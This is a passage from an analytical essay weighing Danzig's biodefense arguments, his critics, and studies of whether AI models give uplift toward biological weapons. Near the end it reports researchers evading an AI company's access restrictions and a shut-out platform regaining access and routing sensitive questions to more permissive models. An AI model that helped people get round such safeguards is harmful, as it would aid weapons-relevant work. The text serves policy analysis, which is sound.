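Some of its proposals closely resemble his. The Belfer Center recommends a reserve of private laboratories and factories modeled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which airlines agree to lend the military their planes in an emergency. In 2009, Danzig cited the military's contracts for civilian aircraft as a model for working with drug companies. Such a reserve was still only a recommendation 17 years later, which suggests that persuading the government to build defenses is at least as hard as thinking of them.

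### Defending against an unknown disease

Air samplers that look for particular agents have the same weakness as a stockpile for particular agents. In 2009 Danzig suggested testing people whose work takes them all over a city, such as postal workers, for early signs of infection, an idea he called futuristic. Britain's Health Security Agency now leads a related program that analyzes the genetic material in samples. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* points out that scientists using this approach don't need to know in advance which organism they are looking for. The Belfer Center wants similar sequencing across the United States, along with more wastewater testing.

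Danzig's windows of reward help identify where wastewater testing would be useful. It detects what infected people have already shed, so it can't give an overnight warning of an anthrax release. It is better suited to a contagious disease, where finding an outbreak even several days after it began could prevent many later infections.

COVID-19 was the first full test of rapid vaccine development. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus in January 2020, volunteers received the first experimental doses in March, and American regulators authorized a vaccine in December. Those eleven months were a small fraction of the decade that Danzig had described as typical, which supports his decision to back speed. But the pandemic also supports his doubts, since about 300,000 Americans had died by the time vaccinations began, and new variants later eroded the protection. If an attacker struck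 every few weeks, a vaccine that took eleven months would arrive after most of the attacks.

The developers also had a head start because researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses. The Belfer Center proposes creating such a head start deliberately, by developing prototype vaccines for the most dangerous virus families. This is a compromise between stockpiling for specific agents and waiting for an unknown one to appear. *The Four Pillars*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that working through a list of virus types is a good way to prepare for natural outbreaks, but argues that it would fail against a determined adversary because nobody could be sure the list was complete.

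Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, gives a reason to think the compromise may hold for now. Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, believes that current tools can help people modify known viruses but can't invent entirely new ones. He concludes that defense depends mainly on being able to stop pandemics of known viruses, plus a few AI-specific measures. If he is right, the Maginot comparison overstates the problem for viruses, at least in the near term, because research on known families would still give defenders a starting point. The comparison still fits a stockpile of finished drugs, which an attacker might evade with a smaller change.

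Coller (2026), in *Defending Against the Next Bioweapon*, advocates mRNA, the technology behind the first American COVID-19 vaccines, arguing that biological weapons can now be designed faster than traditional defenses. But although the vaccine was designed quickly in 2020, testing and manufacturing took up most of the eleven months of development. Gavi stresses that countermeasures must also be tested, approved and produced at scale on short notice, and the Belfer Center therefore wants major hospitals to keep clinical trial teams and contracts ready between emergencies.

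### The cost to ordinary public health

According to Danzig, the United States spent about $50 billion on biodefense between 2001 and 2009. He reported that many health professionals saw this spending as a distraction from influenza, AIDS and drug-resistant tuberculosis, or as money they should redirect to such diseases. They had a serious case, because these diseases were killing people every year and new natural diseases had been appearing at a rate of nearly one every two months since the Second World War.

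Danzig found the view understandable but replied that much of the work protects against both natural disease and bioterrorism. Faster drug development would help against a lethal new influenza, and international disease surveillance would detect natural outbreaks as well as attacks. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) also calls for technology to defend against all biological threats, whatever their source.

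Several of the things Danzig thought most neglected were also cheap enough that funding them would hardly affect the budget for tuberculosis. Besides the $20 million for self-care, he asked for a few million dollars a year for decontamination research, and for two or three times the roughly $20 million then going to the forensic study of microbes.

Danzig's reply is weakest for the expensive part of the program, such as stockpiles of anthrax antitoxin, which do almost nothing for public health unless someone attacks with anthrax. Hospital trial networks and sequencing laboratories, by contrast, are useful in any bad flu season.

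## How likely an attack is, and what AI changes

In 2009, Danzig considered how likely an attack was by distinguishing threats, such as al Qaeda, from lasting risks. He expected most threats to end, and cited a RAND study of 648 terrorist groups, 268 of which had ended for good by 2006, mostly because members went into politics or local police caught them. He expected the risk from biological weapons to grow, because the skills for making them are close to civilian skills that are spreading anyway.

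Danzig warned against planning only for the current enemy, recalling the complaint that the United States fought ten one-year wars in Vietnam instead of one ten-year war. A lasting risk calls for research and training against opponents nobody can yet identify.

He also argued that, apart from the dum-dum bullet, nobody could name an effective weapon that had gone unused. That is too sweeping, since no country has used a hydrogen bomb in war.

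### A forecast without a date

Danzig thought terrorists were cautious and copied one another. Most would prefer explosives they already understood to a slow and uncertain biological program, especially if the police were closing in. The groups that had tried biology (the Rajneeshi cult, Aum Shinrikyo, and al Qaeda before September 11) all had money, long time horizons, and either a safe haven or a low profile.

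Bioterrorism could spread by imitation. Hijackings, kidnappings of diplomats and attacks on tourists all had little precedent, but other groups adopted them after a few succeeded. Danzig expected bioterrorism to catch on more slowly because it is harder. He wrote that no one could reliably calculate whether an attack would come within a year or a decade, but that "its coming seems more likely than not".

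Seventeen years later, no terrorist group has carried out a mass-casualty biological attack. If the chance of a first large attack were 2 percent a year, there would be about a 71 percent chance of seeing none in 17 years, but an attack within 35 years would still be slightly more likely than not. At 10 percent a year, the chance of seeing none in 17 years would be only about 17 percent. The record is therefore evidence against the view, in 2009, that an attack was imminent, but it is hardly any evidence against Danzig's forecast, which had no date. Without a date, the forecast is also of little use to someone setting next year's budget.

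Specialists have not become more certain since then. CGSR (2026), a research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported after a biosecurity workshop that the dangers of two years earlier remained, but people were more aware of the uncertainties.

### What Aum Shinrikyo showed

Aum had most of what Danzig thought a group would need, so it is a good test of his views. He wrote the 2011 CNAS study of the cult with the psychiatrist and terrorism researcher Marc Sageman, the microbiologist Terrance Leighton, Lloyd Hough, Hidemi Yuki, Rui Kotani and Zachary Hosford. Their evidence included interviews with imprisoned members.

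They concluded that Aum's biological program had failed while its chemical program had got much further, and that other groups would probably also find chemical weapons easier. The cult's rigid hierarchy helped it start and fund ambitious programs. The hierarchy also distorted the work, because people who owed their positions to the leader were poor judges of whether his projects were succeeding. The cult kept pursuing these weapons despite repeated accidents and failures, and its nerve gas eventually killed more than a dozen people in the Tokyo subway.

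Danzig and his coauthors compared living with groups like Aum Shinrikyo to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but some are loaded. The comparison is a fair warning about persistent groups, but Aum's case also supports the skeptics. Aum had funds, scientifically trained members and years of freedom from serious police interference, yet it did not produce a working biological weapon, so it never reached the point where it could "reload", or attack repeatedly.

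### Leitenberg's criticism

Milton Leitenberg, an American arms control scholar, thought officials and their advisers had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism. In *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, Leitenberg (2005) criticized Danzig by name for saying in the late 1990s that a small quantity of anthrax could kill hundreds of thousands of people in a city. Leitenberg replied that a far larger quantity might kill anywhere from nobody to 95,000 people.

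By 2009 Danzig was estimating tens of thousands of deaths from the same small quantity. In *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism*, Leitenberg thought a release of about that size would more likely kill hundreds.

Leitenberg also saw a tension in the 2003 paper, where Danzig expected mostly "lesser" attacks in the near future but warned of terrorists striking again and again across the country.

Danzig considered the large anthrax and smallpox attacks far beyond the abilities of any known terrorist group, leaving aside whoever had sent the anthrax letters. A former director of a Western biodefense laboratory told him that experienced microbiologists new to this kind of work would need about five years to master one early stage of a smallpox weapon. A less competent group might need ten years or never manage it.

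Some advocates of the more alarming scenarios cited a secret Pentagon project. They said that about four people, only one of them trained in biology, had made a harmless imitation of anthrax. Leitenberg reported that the team had eight to ten people on site, many with postgraduate degrees, and that four or five experienced weapons specialists checked their work. The project was meant to test methods of detecting such a site, so its organizers had made sure the team would succeed.

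Gerald Epstein, a science policy expert, gave the main reply in testimony to Congress in February 2005. He argued that because defenses take years to build, terrorists' current abilities matter less than the spread of biotechnology, which will inevitably bring such weapons within their reach. Leitenberg answered that "inevitably" is longer than "several" years. He has been right so far, but his answer doesn't refute Epstein's long-term argument.

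Much of the disagreement stems from the difference between a threat and a risk. Leitenberg wanted evidence about the abilities of actual groups, and complained that officials offered studies of American vulnerability instead. Danzig thought a country that waited for such evidence would start preparing too late. But every country has many vulnerabilities, and calling one a risk doesn't show that it deserves money more than the others.

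Leitenberg judged threats mostly by the number of deaths they had caused. He compared the five Americans killed by bioterrorism in this century with the roughly 99,000 who died each year after catching infections in hospital. This standard works well for ranking continuing problems but poorly for rare disasters. Leitenberg did not apply it strictly himself, since in 2005 he took the danger of pandemic influenza very seriously although the last such pandemic had been decades earlier.

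Leitenberg (2009) also argued, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, that terrorists were learning from constant warnings why they should want these weapons. Danzig's distinction does not answer this complaint, and there is some evidence for it. In a 1999 message, al Qaeda's second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahri, wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemy kept expressing concern about how easy they were to make.

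### The problem of practical skill

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), and Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), gave a deeper reason for doubt. Both emphasized tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. In the Soviet program, even scientists who had the written procedures could struggle for years to repeat the work at a new site. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also stressed management and teamwork. Secrecy harms both, so a hidden terrorist cell would be at a disadvantage even if it recruited good scientists.

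These two books challenge the general assumption that materials and instructions are enough to make an effective weapon. They do not specifically address Danzig's papers. Danzig accepted part of the point in 2009, when he wrote that general knowledge should not be equated with the ability to make such a weapon. He still thought the obstacles were modest compared with those facing a nuclear terrorist, and getting lower.

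Tacit knowledge also affects reload. If skill comes from practice, a team that has succeeded once should find the next batch easier, as Danzig assumed. He also assumed that the team could readily teach others, but the Soviet experience suggests this would be difficult. A campaign might therefore falter if the police arrested one or two key people or forced the group to move.

The difficulty of acquiring the skills for an attack does not stop people who already have them. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist who had worked for decades in the Army's biodefense laboratory. By Leitenberg's figures, perhaps several hundred American scientists worked with the most closely controlled agents before 2001, and 14,797 were authorized to do so in 2008. He therefore thought the biodefense program was increasing the danger of an attack by an insider.

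### Whether AI can supply the skill

An AI model can answer questions at every step, which a manual can't. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it.

Early assessments found that AI added little risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack beyond what the internet already allowed. It also noted that information is only part of what an attacker needs.

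In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that assessments of this kind create false confidence because they overrate the importance of tacit knowledge. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined individual can do difficult laboratory work, but that work was chemistry, and Aum got much further with chemistry than with biology.

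Experiments are better evidence. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers gave beginners biology problems to solve on a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, or by a factor of about three and a half. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is higher because it is a ratio of odds. On one test, a long-form virology exercise, AI made no clear difference.

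The laboratory results are much less striking. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone, without instruction in the techniques, on tasks that stood in for the stages of making a virus. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

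Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With only nine successes, the trial could not measure AI's effect on completion precisely. The results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

The trial showed signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the group without AI, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

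So the models of mid-2025 did not give beginners the practical skill that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel describe. But five people managed the core tasks without AI, which suggests that the barrier is not absolute, at least in a fully equipped laboratory. Much better models have appeared since.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense finds the newer evidence more alarming. It cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they had a leading AI model. It also cites rapid change from one generation of models to the next. But the trials scored only the plans, and the laboratory study is a reason not to assume that a better plan would produce a working weapon.

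### Evidence from an AI developer

In 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections with its model Claude Opus 4, including measures against help with biological weapons, and called this a precaution. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), evaluations had clearly shown that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. By September 2026 the company could no longer give that assurance for its current models. It could not rule the danger out, though it had not demonstrated it either.

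The company also described five cases in which researchers had used its models for work that could support biological weapons development. Two involved research that could make viruses more dangerous, one the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and two toxins or venoms. The users were working scientists, several with links to state programs, and they had evaded the company's restrictions on access from their countries. Anthropic did not claim they intended harm, and said the cases were not evidence of an imminent attack.

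The amount of help varied. In the bird flu case, the company's filters had limited the researcher to weak models, and the company judged that the models had helped mainly with clerical work. In the case involving the smallpox family, a newer model drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. That saves an expert time, but it doesn't show that a beginner could do the experiments.

Outsiders can't check the company's judgments because it withheld the countries, institutions and techniques. Still, the cases involve people who were left out of the trials of beginners. A scientist who already has the practical skill may gain more from AI than a student who has never worked in a laboratory.

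### Danzig on AI, and what AI does to his argument

Danzig has written about AI, but not mainly as a tool for making biological weapons. His 2018 CNAS paper, *Technology Roulette*, warns that militaries racing for technological superiority may lose control of what they build. He mentions both pathogens and AI systems as things that another country might release by accident, which would then affect the United States too. His 2025 RAND paper urges the national security establishment to act quickly on AI, but its subject is cybersecurity.

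Danzig's papers on "reload," the ability to repeat an attack, predate today's AI models, so applying them to AI is an inference. AI could affect three parts of his argument: whether a group can produce a weapon in the first place, how varied the available agents are, and whether the group can reload.

Danzig thought the first production was the hard part, so it matters most. Suppose that 100 groups try, one succeeds, and that group carries out five attacks before the police catch it. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely, the expected number of attacks would rise from five to seven, even if each campaign stayed the same length. The 1.4 comes from beginners doing harmless laboratory tasks, so the example is not a forecast, but it shows how reload would multiply even modest uplift.

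Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, thinks AI has not yet removed the physical barriers to making a pathogen, but he wants governments to decide in advance what they will do if that changes. One of his warning signs is evidence that someone without advanced training has used AI to solve experimental problems that previously required an expert's judgment.

AI may also give attackers more agents to choose from. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that a Stanford team used AI to design a synthetic virus not found in nature. This weakens Kaelber's reassurance that current tools can only help people modify known viruses, but it does not show that anyone can design a dangerous virus to specification.

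Anthropic had built its biological filter to keep beginners from recreating known weapons, so the research on new toxins and venoms went largely unimpeded. Danzig saw the same difficulty in drug stockpiles. Anthropic now favors giving advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

AI probably makes the least difference to repeating an attack, because Danzig already considered that the easy part. AI might still help a group train replacements for members it had lost, when the need to pass on tacit knowledge would otherwise slow a campaign. Cutting off a group's access to AI after a first attack might not stop the next one, because its members would have learned from doing the work.

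AI companies' records could also help the police, because biological programs give outsiders few signs to notice and a request to a commercial model adds one. This advantage is limited. One of the platforms that Anthropic shut out in May 2026 regained access within days and sent sensitive questions to more permissive models, and a group that runs a model on its own computers leaves no records with any company.
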